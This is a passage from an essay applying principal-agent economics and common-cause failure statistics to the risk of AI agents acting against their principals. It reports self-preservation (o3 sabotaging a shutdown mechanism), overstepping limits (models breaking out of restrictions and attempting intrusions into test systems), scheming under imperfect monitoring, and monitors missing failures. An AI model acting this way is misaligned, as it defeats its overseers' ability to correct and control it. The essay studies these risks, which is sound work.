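Economists also usually assume that a court will enforce whatever contract the parties write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield emphasise how much outside support even ordinary contracts need. Courts and police enforce them formally, and other people enforce them informally by criticising or refusing to do business with anyone who breaks them. An AI system that the police could not restrain would have little to fear from either kind of enforcement. Repeated dealing gives many people a reason to keep their bargains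 without a court, but it might not help much if the system could gain more by taking what it wanted than by continuing to trade.

A reward function has gaps for the same reasons that a contract does. The difficulty therefore remains even if, as some people have replied, nobody will sign legal contracts with an AI and developers will instead set its motives directly, with no need for a court to enforce them. It may even get worse, because an AI that expects its designers to rewrite its reward function could withhold information to stop them, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note.

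A second reply is that people would stop using AI agents if they found that they couldn't make them follow instructions, so most agents in use would be ones people can control. This reasoning works well for failures that come early and do little damage, but poorly for systems like Christiano's influence-seekers, which cause no trouble until they can get away with it. Stopping is also expensive for a company whose competitors carry on, and the pause OpenAI began in September 2026 lasted only eleven days.

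While AI agents are roughly as capable as people, existing institutions can still punish their operators and shut the agents down. Later, other AI systems might help with enforcement. But the modest losses in economists' models depend on enforcement, which may not improve as fast as the agents do.

### What agents do with their gains

Christiano thinks his scenario requires only ordinary agency rents. In his scenario, AI systems whose aims differ from their principals' would collect these rents, which would add up over time to more influence over the future than humans have. The main damage would come later, when the systems used that influence outside any task they had been given.

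In the catering model, each job creates a surplus of 70, of which the agent keeps 10 and the owner gets 60. Suppose the agent saves its whole share and the owner spends hers. Each job leaves her better off, and the agent's rent is only 10 each time, but after enough jobs the agent could buy the building and evict her. An economist could not foresee this from the size of the rent, which measures the agent's gain from each job but not what it plans to do with the money.

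Hanson knew of this possibility but treated it as a separate and familiar worry. His essay said that AIs that had to be paid might save and eventually control most capital, but that this wasn't what Christiano feared. Christiano replied that it wasn't very different from what he had described. The two agreed that the AIs' owners would get most of the income at first. Hanson compared AIs to slaves, whose owners took most of what the slaves earned above subsistence, so an AI could grow rich only from rent its owner failed to capture.

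That rent could take forms other than money, such as spare computing time, access to accounts or influence over people. A system that its operator switches off after every task can't accumulate any of these unless it can store them somewhere, which is one reason to care about what agents can keep between tasks.

The two men differ more over how bad the outcome would be. Hanson has compared living among far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they care most that the locals obey the law and respect their property. Even a small share of a vast economy could then support a comfortable human retirement. Christiano thinks property rights are less secure, especially in space, and he minds losing influence over the long-term future even if human income keeps rising. Agency theory can't settle that disagreement, which is partly about values.

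Christiano also altered Hanson's story of the child ruler. A child who picks cleverer advisers may gain from them and still lose when the neighbouring king does the same, because keeping up with him forces her to hand over more and more decisions that she can't follow. Hanson asked for a concrete model in which both rivals end up worse off, and the prisoner's dilemma is one. If each ruler gains 60 by delegating more but makes the other lose 80, both will delegate and each will end up 20 worse off. Nobody has shown that real delegation to AI produces gains and losses like these, but the example shows that principals can all end up worse off even when each has good reason to delegate. Hanson's question was whether the child is better off with smarter agents of her own, which does not cover this case.

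### Deposed rulers as a reference class

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Armstrong disputed which past cases (the "reference class") should guide expectations about AI. Hanson relied mostly on firms and contracts, but Armstrong turned to royal courts, where a minister might be able to remove his king and take over the state that would otherwise have punished him.

A commenter objected that Armstrong's examples suffered from "an obvious huge selection bias". Armstrong had found his child kings by looking through rulers who had been deposed, so the examples could not be used to estimate how often child kings were deposed. The commenter suggested comparing child rulers with adult ones. If advisers deposed both equally often, the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser would seem not to matter much. Hanson similarly said that a few historical betrayals are hardly evidence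 that agency problems are larger on average when agents are smarter.

Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, including those who died peacefully. About 35% were deposed, which the study defined as being murdered or forced to abdicate by domestic opponents, or dying in a civil war.

The rate depended heavily on how the throne passed from one ruler to the next.

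| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign in years | Average age on taking the throne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son inherits | 451 | 16% | 21.6 | 26.0 |
| Elite elects or selects the ruler | 386 | 49% | 12.4 | 30.4 |
| Eldest brother inherits | 124 | 57% | 9.1 | 35.3 |

There were roughly 0.7 depositions per 100 years of rule where the eldest son inherited, 4 where the elite chose the ruler and 6 where the eldest brother inherited. The figures also depend on the definition of deposition. In an older reference work that leaves out most murders and deaths in civil war, the shares are 8%, 21% and 43%.

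Most of the people who deposed these monarchs belonged to the circle the monarchs relied on. Kokkonen and Sundell found that depositions by groups outside the elite, such as peasants or townspeople, were almost unheard of, with three possible exceptions, including the French Revolution. They also cite the political scientist Milan Svolik, who found that most rulers of authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2008 left office by unconstitutional means, and that members of the ruling elite organised more than two-thirds of these removals.

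But "elite" is broader than "agent". A brother with a claim to the throne may never have worked for the king, and a great lord might command his own army. A ruler's appointed servants must therefore have led a smaller share of depositions than the elite as a whole, but Kokkonen and Sundell don't separate the two groups.

*Killing Kings* (2011), by the criminologist Manuel Eisner, covers 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. According to the University of Cambridge, where Eisner worked, murder accounted for 15% of their deaths, or about ten murders for every 1,000 years of rule. Murders intended to put a rival on the throne were the most common, followed by murders by neighbouring rulers, murders for personal revenge and, last, killings by outsiders such as an angry mob. Only some of these murders were betrayals by an agent, since a neighbouring king, for example,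 was not his victim's agent.

Eisner also found that young monarchs were especially likely to be murdered, which gives some support to Armstrong. Kokkonen and Sundell's averages suggest the opposite, because the system whose rulers came to the throne youngest was also the safest. Both findings can be true, since inheritance by the eldest son tended to produce younger kings while protecting them in other ways, and within any one system a boy might still have been in more danger than a man.

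Chen and Lin (2026), in *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China*, provide evidence closer to Hanson's example. They examined 1,948 rulers of 448 states from 1046 BCE to 1911 and found that 35.7% of the rulers were killed or forced to commit suicide. Peasant uprisings caused only 1.4% of the regicides. Relatives, trusted ministers and invading armies caused the rest, and members of the court were far more dangerous to the ruler than the masses were. A ruler who depended on a regency of ministers when he came to the throne was a weak principal whose agents governed for him, and he was more likely to be killed. But regencies may have been more common when a dynasty was already in trouble, and that trouble could have raised the death rate by itself.

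These studies avoid the selection problem because they include rulers whom nobody betrayed. They show that powerful people with access to a ruler often removed him, at least where the rules of succession were weak. But none measured how clever the ministers were, so they cannot show whether smarter agents betray more often. An AI agent also lacks some of what made courtiers dangerous, such as a family claim to the throne or a private army, and may have advantages that no courtier had.

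They also illustrate how a low rate per agent can go with a high rate per principal. Suppose each of the 961 European monarchs had 50 courtiers and every deposition had one ringleader. About 35% of the monarchs would have been deposed, but fewer than 1% of the courtiers would have led a deposition.

The difference between the systems of succession matters for Armstrong's claim that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it. Kokkonen and Sundell attribute the greater safety of kings with young heirs to the incentives of the people around them. A son can usually wait for his father to die, while a brother of nearly the same age as the king may never get his turn. A known heir also gives the nobles someone who will go on rewarding their loyalty. This resembles the owner's contract, in which honest work has to be worth more to the agent than the alternative. Inheritance by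 the eldest son spread slowly, though, from only a few states in Spain and Portugal in 1000 to every surviving European monarchy in 1801. Institutions can greatly reduce betrayal, but people who rely on them to control AI may not have centuries to develop them.

### Language models as agents

Researchers have also begun to apply agency theory directly to AI systems. An early attempt, Phelps and Ranson's *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), gave agents based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task in which the agent's inclinations conflicted with its principal's wishes. Both models overrode the principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more subtly when the researchers changed who knew what, whereas GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its existing values.

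This differs from the textbook prediction that a smarter agent should be better at exploiting whatever its principal can't see. But a comparison of two models, both now long out of date, can't establish a trend in either direction. An override also doesn't count as a principal-agent failure if OpenAI intended it when training the model to hold to certain values.

Phelps and Ranson pointed out that people who use a pre-trained model did not design it. They argued that accounts of alignment that assume a single designer and a single agent leave this out, because in practice many people and many AI agents with different values must deal with one another. The user is like an employer who hires someone already trained by another firm, and cannot simply impose the values she would like.

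*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) extends the idea to systems in which one language model supervises others. The supervisor divides a task into parts, assigns them to sub-agents and combines their answers. This makes it a principal, although it may also be a human's agent.

The supervisor cannot see everything its sub-agents do. Each sub-agent has its own documents, tools and context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The supervisor's context window is limited too, so it can't read everything they have all read. It also can't easily work out their intentions from their internal calculations. A human principal faces the simpler problem that checking all of an agent's work may take longer than doing it. Anyone who could observe everything without effort would have much less reason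 to delegate.

Rauba and colleagues apply this framework to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They classify scheming during a task as hidden action, like that of the idle agent in the catering model. If the system pretends to be trustworthy to gain access that it will exploit later, they classify the case as hidden information, like that of a seller who conceals a car's faults. In the second case they treat public release as equivalent to signing the contract, because by then the developer has made its decision based on the behaviour it saw.

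They describe scheming as a rational response to imperfect monitoring when an AI system has different aims from its principal, has private information, and knows when people are overseeing it. They give no new estimate of how often these conditions hold. Economists can usually assume that a worker would like more money for less effort, but whether an AI system has a conflicting aim at all is often in dispute.

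Training an AI system to optimise an objective does not guarantee that it will pursue that objective, or any other, consistently. A model that carelessly attacks the wrong company's servers, for example, can cause harm without calculating that the attack is worth more to it than good behaviour. Rauba and colleagues therefore don't fully answer the objection that language models aren't the rational maximisers of economic theory. They reply that the assumption is more natural for AI than for people because developers train these systems to optimise an objective.

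They propose a remedy from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules will lead people with private information to behave as the designer wants. They suggest adapting reputation scores, contests between agents, and audits triggered by unusual behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had earlier proposed a test based on the economics of signalling. Employers can sometimes identify able applicants by their education, if less able applicants would find it much harder to get. Similarly, an AI's willingness to ask for human input might reveal how well aligned it is, if human intervention would be worse for a badly aligned system than for a well aligned one.

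Such methods work only if the reward or penalty matters to the agent. The catering agent works hard because it values 25. A language model receives no wage, and promising it one may not change what it does. Computing time might motivate a system that wanted to keep running, but it would also give a possibly misaligned agent more resources.

A principal can instead restrict what the agent is able to do. Economists who study how much freedom to allow usually assume that the restrictions hold. With AI, whether restrictions hold is an engineering question, and in 2026 models got past them at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

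On the other hand, an AI agent's developers can rerun a recorded incident with different evidence, as Anthropic did after the break-ins, which no employer can do with a manager. In the catering model, the owner could make the agent bid for the same contract a hundred times under slightly different conditions and watch what it does. This reveals much of the agent's hidden information if it behaves the same way whether or not it knows that she is watching. If it can tell when she is watching, she may learn only how it behaves under observation.

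## From an average rate to the chance of at least one failure

Suppose a developer knows how its agents behave when nobody is watching, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of doing grave damage through a principal-agent failure in the coming year. The chance that at least one does so still depends on how many agents there are and whether they tend to fail separately or together.

### Independent chances

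Call the chance for a single agent *p*. The agent gets through the year without a grave failure with probability 1 − *p*. If the agents are independent, meaning that the fate of one is no clue to the fate of another, these probabilities multiply. Two agents both get through with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* agents with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Either no agent fails or at least one does, so the chance of at least one failure is

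1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 1,000, the chance of no failures is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one.

The product *np* is the expected number of failures, though it is commonly used as a shortcut for the chance of at least one. Here it is exactly one failure a year, but in any given year this fleet has a 37% chance of no failures, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more.

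The shortcut *np* is accurate when *np* is small. Expanding (1 − *p*)ⁿ gives 1 − *np* + *n*(*n* − 1)*p*²/2, plus further terms that hardly matter when *np* is far below one. The exact probability of at least one failure is therefore roughly (*np*)²/2 lower than *np*. With *p* = 0.1%, the shortcut gives 1% for ten agents, and the exact figure is 0.996%. For 100 agents, the figures are 10% and 9.5%. For 2,000 agents, the shortcut gives an impossible 200%, while the exact figure is 86%.

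Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the shortcut 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *np* where it no longer works. In their example, a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, so *np* is 1. They are right that the model would produce one harmful output a day on average, but it would produce none on 37% of days.

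Their experiments also show why an average rate can mislead even when the chances are independent. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 1.0% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 27.1% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. If every request had carried even a 0.1% chance per answer, 10,000 tries would almost certainly have drawn a harmful answer to all of them. Most drew none, so the risk must have been concentrated in a minority of requests. These are cases of misuse, but the same arithmetic applies to principal-agent failures.

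Concentration of this kind raises the chance of at least one failure above what the formula gives. The extreme case is a fleet like the one in which a single agent emptied a pension fund, where the chance of at least one failure is 100% even though the average rate is only 0.1%.

### One shared fate

Now suppose the 1,000 agents are copies of one model, and anything that makes one fail makes all of them fail. The probability of at least one failure then falls from 63% to 0.1%, because there is one chance of failure instead of 1,000 independent ones. The expected number of failures is still one (0.001 × 1,000), since any failure involves all 1,000 agents.

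The chance of at least one failure is at least as high as the chance for any single agent, and at most the sum of the chances for all of them. With 1,000 agents at 0.1% each, it can be anywhere between 0.1% and 100%. If failures are independent, it is 63%. It reaches 100% if no two agents can fail together and one always fails, as would happen if they competed for a prize that only one could seize and one always did. For a given average rate, when more of the failures happen in the same years, fewer years have any failure, but those years have more of them.

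For two agents the relation is exact. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both fail as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. In their example, one system errs 10% of the time and the other 5%. If the errors are independent, both systems err together 0.5% of the time, and at least one errs 14.5% of the time. If the errors overlap as much as possible, the figures are 5% and 10%.

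Gorbett and colleagues studied AI systems that check one another's work. An error goes undetected when both systems make the same mistake, and the overlap makes this ten times as likely. A fleet of identical agents is less likely to contain a failure than a varied fleet with the same average rate, but its members are worse at catching each other's failures. Dependence between agents therefore lowers the risk of disaster if one agent can cause it alone, but dependence between an agent and its monitor raises the risk if both must fail.

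Uncertainty about the failure rate also makes agents' failures correlated. If a new training method has a 90% chance of producing harmless agents and a 10% chance of producing agents that each fail with probability 1%, the average is still 0.1% per agent, but the chance of at least one failure among 1,000 is now 10%. Christiano had this kind of uncertainty, since he thought influence-seeking systems might appear almost every time or much less often. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) applies the same reasoning across companies, treating severe misalignment in one developer's model as evidence about how hard alignment is for everyone, because the theoretical reasons for misalignment are not specific to one training method.

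### Partly shared failures

Engineers who design nuclear plants face this problem when they install backup pumps. Two pumps are much safer than one if they fail independently, but a flood or a design fault can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and often describe it with the beta-factor model. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) explains that the model splits each component's failure rate into a part for independent failures and a part for events that disable the whole group. *β* is the fraction of the rate that comes from group events.

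For AI agents, each year then brings a chance *βp* that all of them fail together, and each agent also has a separate chance (1 − *β*)*p* of failing alone. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *βp*)(1 − (1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ

The table applies this to the fleet of 1,000.

| Share of each agent's risk that is common to all (*β*) | Chance of at least one failure | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|
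| 0% | 63% | Practically zero |
| 5% | 61% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 55% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 50% | 39% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

If a small share of the risk is common to all copies, simultaneous failure becomes a real possibility, but the chance of at least one failure hardly changes. That chance becomes small only when almost all of the risk is common. Even when 90% is common, the chance is nearly 100 times what it would be if all of it were. A fleet of copies therefore has about the same chance of at least one failure as a single copy only if the copies have almost no independent ways of failing.

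*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher values when components share their design, environment or maintenance. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes a scoring method for digital control systems in nuclear plants that gives at most 30%, and only to a system with the worst rating in every category. At 30%, the fleet would have a 50% chance of at least one failure. Copies of an AI model could well exceed 30%, because they have identical weights, while two pumps from the same factory always differ slightly.

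The beta-factor model assumes that either one agent fails alone or all of them fail together. The alpha-factor model also covers the cases in between, by giving separate probabilities for failures that involve exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. According to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), engineers usually have plenty of data on how often a component fails but very little on how many others fail with it. People lack good data on both for grave failures by AI agents.

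It also matters whether the agents fail at the same time. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* reports that there is no generally accepted definition of a common cause failure, but that the nuclear industry's definition requires the faults to exist at the same time or within a short interval. A thousand agents with the same bad disposition might not meet this condition. If they encounter the situation that triggers it at different times, people can take the first failure as a warning about the other 999. But that failure may come too late to serve as a warning if the agents are all waiting for the same opportunity, as in Christiano's worst case.

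A failure can also spread. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes common shocks, such as a faulty update to a model that many agents use, from contagion between agents that share tools or login details. Contagion adds failures after the first one, so it raises the average rate and the damage but not the chance of a first failure. The paper also shows that agents built on entirely different models can still create a common risk if they react to one another and to a changing environment.

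### Wider spread

The commenter on *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* who first asked about the chance of at least one failure expected AI to widen the spread of outcomes. A wider spread can greatly raise the chance of an extreme loss even if the average stays the same.

Suppose losses from delegation follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, counting gains as negative losses. A loss above 4 then has a probability of about 1 in 32,000. If the standard deviation doubles to 2 and the mean stays at zero, that probability rises to 1 in 44, because 4 is now only two standard deviations from the mean. Among 1,000 independent agents, the chance of at least one such loss rises from 3% to near certainty.

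The chance of a smaller loss rises much less, from 16% to 31% for a loss above 1. The huge increase for losses above 4 also depends on assuming a normal distribution, in which extreme outcomes are very rare. Under a distribution where a loss twice as large is a quarter as likely, doubling every outcome makes large losses only four times as common, though they would have been far more common to begin with. The commenter's conclusion that risk rises holds in both cases, but the size of the increase depends on how quickly the probability falls as losses get larger, and there is little evidence about that.

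AI could widen the spread of outcomes without improving the average if it let principals act on a larger scale without making better choices. A buyer who breaks even on average will still do so with ten times the budget, but his largest gains and losses will be ten times as large. If an AI buyer has better judgement, the average stays the same only if competition passes the benefit on to customers. This also assumes that the safeguards don't change, so that the same spending limits apply and the same few auditors review much larger and faster decisions.

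All of this seems unlikely to hold for long. Firms adopt AI agents because they expect to do better with them, and a firm that hands over a larger budget has good reason to impose tighter limits. But better average results protect only weakly against extreme losses. With a standard deviation of 2, the mean would have to improve by 4 to bring the chance of a loss above 4 back to 1 in 32,000. A spending limit that stopped losses at 3 would rule out such a loss, provided the agent could not get around it.

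The commenter expected the wider spread but gave no data for it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence. The researchers gave models the same task at least 30 times and separated the errors that recurred on every run (bias) from those that changed from run to run (variance). Variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned longer and took more actions. The researchers expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal.

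Their measure is a share of the total error, so it can rise while both kinds of error fall. In one experiment, models learned to imitate a simple optimisation procedure, and the larger models reduced bias faster than variance. This suggests that capable models' remaining failures will be hard to predict, but it doesn't show that their users' gains and losses will spread out.

### What counts as one chance

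The calculations so far treat the number of agents, *n*, as known, but AI agents are harder to count than employees. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets a future version of Claude improve his home internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself, consults a GPT model and works with a group of small Qwen models. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The Claudes could be counted as one agent, because they started as identical copies, or as 18, because each has its own task and memory.

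Arbel and colleagues, who are lawyers and a philosopher, want courts to be able to deter harmful AI agents directly. They propose to count any collection of AI systems that acts on a coherent set of goals as one agent, because a penalty works only if it falls on something that shares the wrongdoer's goals. They admit that this definition is hard to apply. Instances may exist only briefly, and models from different companies can work as a team. An agent's weights, instructions and memory can change piece by piece until nothing of the original is left. Two instances can also behave alike while pursuing different goals.

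Arbel and colleagues infer from shutdown experiments by Palisade Research that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. In these experiments, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the instructions added that the computer held the only copy of the model. But the added sentence also told the model that it would never run again, so the result is weak evidence about how models regard their copies.

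Calculating the chance of at least one failure requires knowing whether failures are independent. Shared goals are a good test for deciding whom to punish, but not for judging independence. Two copies with unrelated goals can both fail because they trust the same false web page, while a harmful goal shared by two copies can lead to only one failure if the other copy never gets access to anything important.

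The right unit therefore depends on the cause of the failure. If an agent fails because it misreads one document, each task is a separate chance of failure. If trouble builds up in an agent's memory over months, the instance is the better unit. If the cause is a disposition in the weights, the whole model counts as a single chance, and a disposition that comes from shared training data may extend to a whole family of models. A flawed training method or weak supervision could affect everything a developer makes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly sorts plant components into common-cause groups by whether they share a mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

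One failure can have causes at several of these levels. In Anthropic's break-ins, a configuration mistake gave several Claude models the same opportunity, but they did not all behave the same way.

### How far AI systems fail together

Identical copies of a model don't always fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a correlation of 0.80 between the errors in repeated answers from the same model, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. Between different models of similar accuracy, the correlation was 0.42. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, nine of 43 runs went beyond the intended scope, whereas either all or none would have done so if the copies always failed together.

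Models from different developers also tend to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Errors were more similar when models came from the same company or had the same architecture, but accurate models also had more similar errors regardless of who made them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

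Using models from different families reduces shared errors only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and read the judgements from the models' internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for pairs within a family and 8.9% for pairs across families, and it was slightly higher across families when the judgements were read with another method. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers or model families may overstate how diverse a group of models is. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

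Large groups can fail together more often than comparisons of pairs suggest. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed the same 17. A standard statistical model, fitted to the correlations between pairs, predicted about seven. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families all misjudged the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

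Part of this comes from the questions. In Chen's test, at least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. When he removed the answer options from 79 of them, every model failed the same ten. When models can guess from a list, at least one in a group will usually guess right. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of research on how alike models' open-ended answers are. They argue that much of the measured similarity comes from the models answering the same prompt, though some remains after allowing for this. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because in Kohli's test the difficulty of the items for humans accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

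Kohli calculated that his nine judges were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Using such a figure as *n* in the formula for at least one failure would be a mistake. For 1,000 agents with the average correlation he found, 0.39, his method gives about 2.6 independent votes. With *n* = 2.6, the formula gives a 0.26% chance of at least one failure, while the beta-factor model with the same correlation gives 46%.

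Either figure could be right. Suppose about one year in 390 is a bad year, in which each agent has a 39% chance of failing, and no agent fails in other years. The average rate is again 0.1% and the correlation 0.39, but the chance of at least one failure is 0.26%. Chen proves that for three or more systems, the correlations between pairs can't determine how often all of them fail. For the same reason, they can't determine how often none fail, so researchers need to observe whole groups of agents to estimate the chance of at least one failure.

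All of these studies measure mistakes on questions with known answers. There is less evidence on models' tendency to act against a principal. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) compared 13 leading models and found that the most pronounced misaligned motives across them were a bias in favour of AI interests and excessive compliance with users. This suggests a common cause in how developers train models. However, *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports that the type of misbehaviour depends on the model family, and that families sometimes have opposite tendencies in the same situation.

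*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine providers in 904 scenarios that measured honesty, safety and similar qualities under pressure. All the families were weak at resisting adversarial inputs, but the share of scenarios that a model passed ranged from 43% to 90%. Anthropic's three models were all in the top four, and Mistral's three were the bottom three. Models that did well in one category also tended to do well in others. This suggests that bad behaviour of several kinds is concentrated in certain models and developers, though it doesn't mean that different models fail in the same scenarios. If grave failures follow the same pattern, the average rate across all AI agents will be a poor guide to how often the worst ones fail.

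### One rate, several totals

A 0.1% failure rate means little unless its unit is specified, such as a model or a task. Suppose there are five developers, each with two families of five models, and each model runs as 20 instances, for 1,000 instances in all. Each instance carries out 1,000 tasks a year. In the table, we apply a 0.1% chance of failure to each possible unit, and assume that everything inside a unit fails together and that separate units are independent.

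| What counts as one chance | Number of chances | Chance of at least one failure | Instances that fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI agents | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Developer | 5 | 0.5% | 200 |
| Family of models | 10 | 1.0% | 100 |
| Model | 50 | 4.9% | 20 |
| Instance | 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| Task | 1,000,000 | Practically 100% | 1 |

In every row except the bottom one, each instance has a 0.1% chance of failing during the year, and the expected number of failing instances is one. The bottom row describes much more dangerous agents, because a 0.1% chance of failure per task gives each instance a 63% chance of failing at least once a year. If 0.1% is instead the yearly rate for each instance, the rate per task must be about one in a million, and the chance that at least one instance fails is again 63%.

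Real agents probably face risks at several levels at once. Suppose 40% of each instance's risk is specific to it, 30% is shared by all copies of its model, 20% by all its developer's agents, and 10% by every agent in the world. The chance of at least one failure is then 34%, and almost all of it comes from instances that fail alone.

Those lone failures may not matter most. If the 0.1% is instead a rate of serious misbehaviour, and grave damage requires at least 20 instances to misbehave together, the chance of grave damage falls to 1.6%. In that case the threshold should apply to the damage from the whole incident, because each agent's share might fall below it. Anyone making an estimate therefore has to determine how much harm one instance can do alone, which depends on the access and permissions people give it as well as on how often it fails.

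## What tests of current models say about rare failures

To estimate how often an agent fails, developers give it tasks and check what it does. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a principal-agent failure. Its failure rate must be low, but a rate too low to show up in the tests could still produce hundreds of failures if people then give the agent millions of tasks.

### How much a clean record rules out

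An agent that fails each task independently with probability *p* passes *m* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* for which this would happen less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ᵐ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*m*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If an agent passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%, or 300 failures per million tasks. An agent that failed that often would still pass all 10,000 tests about one time in twenty.

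The true rate may be far below the bound. Estimating it requires a view of how likely each rate seemed before the tests. Someone who initially considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would, after the tests, expect about 100 failures in the next million tasks and put the chance of at least one at 99%. Someone who initially thought most agents had a rate of practically zero would give much lower figures after the same tests.

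Enough tests would settle the disagreement, but running that many is impractical when a task takes an agent several hours. By the formula for at least one failure, a 5% chance over a million tasks corresponds to a rate of roughly one failure in 20 million tasks. Bringing the upper bound down to that rate takes about 58 million tests without a failure, or 58 for each of the million tasks.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and that the developer notices every failure. If the 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios run 100 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the agent fails, then *m* is 100 and the bound is 3%. If the checker catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles.

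The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a monitor to detect models that cheat in its evaluations. It treats the cheating rates in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. In one case, a setup mistake had made a cybersecurity test impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert.

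Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search overlooked some other transcripts of runs with internet access, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For the later search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. A Claude reviewer may overlook some of the same things as the Claude models it reviews.

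### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only pass or fail doesn't measure how likely the agent was to fail. An agent with a one-in-five chance of failing and an agent with a one-in-a-billion chance can both pass. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this probability and used it to forecast failures that had not yet occurred.

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Researchers can measure it by asking the same query many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. If the behaviour is a particular answer, such as choosing option B, they can read its probability directly from the model in a single step.

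Once people are using the model, it receives *n* queries with elicitation probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. The highest of these is the worst-query risk. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query draws out the behaviour when the model answers each of them once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure across all queries, calculated with a separate probability for each query. It can be much higher than worst-query risk, which is the highest probability for any single query. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.002%, the worst-query risk is 0.002%, but the aggregate risk is 86%.

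A developer who tests 1,000 queries has probably not tested the most dangerous of the 100,000 that users will send. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the test. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. They plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They fit a straight line to these points and extend it to rarer queries.

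Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, gives the reason for expecting a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. The researchers assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the points lie close to a straight line.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 0.1% and the highest is 1%. A line through these two points alone gives the forecasts in the table. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by two-thirds.

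| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Test |
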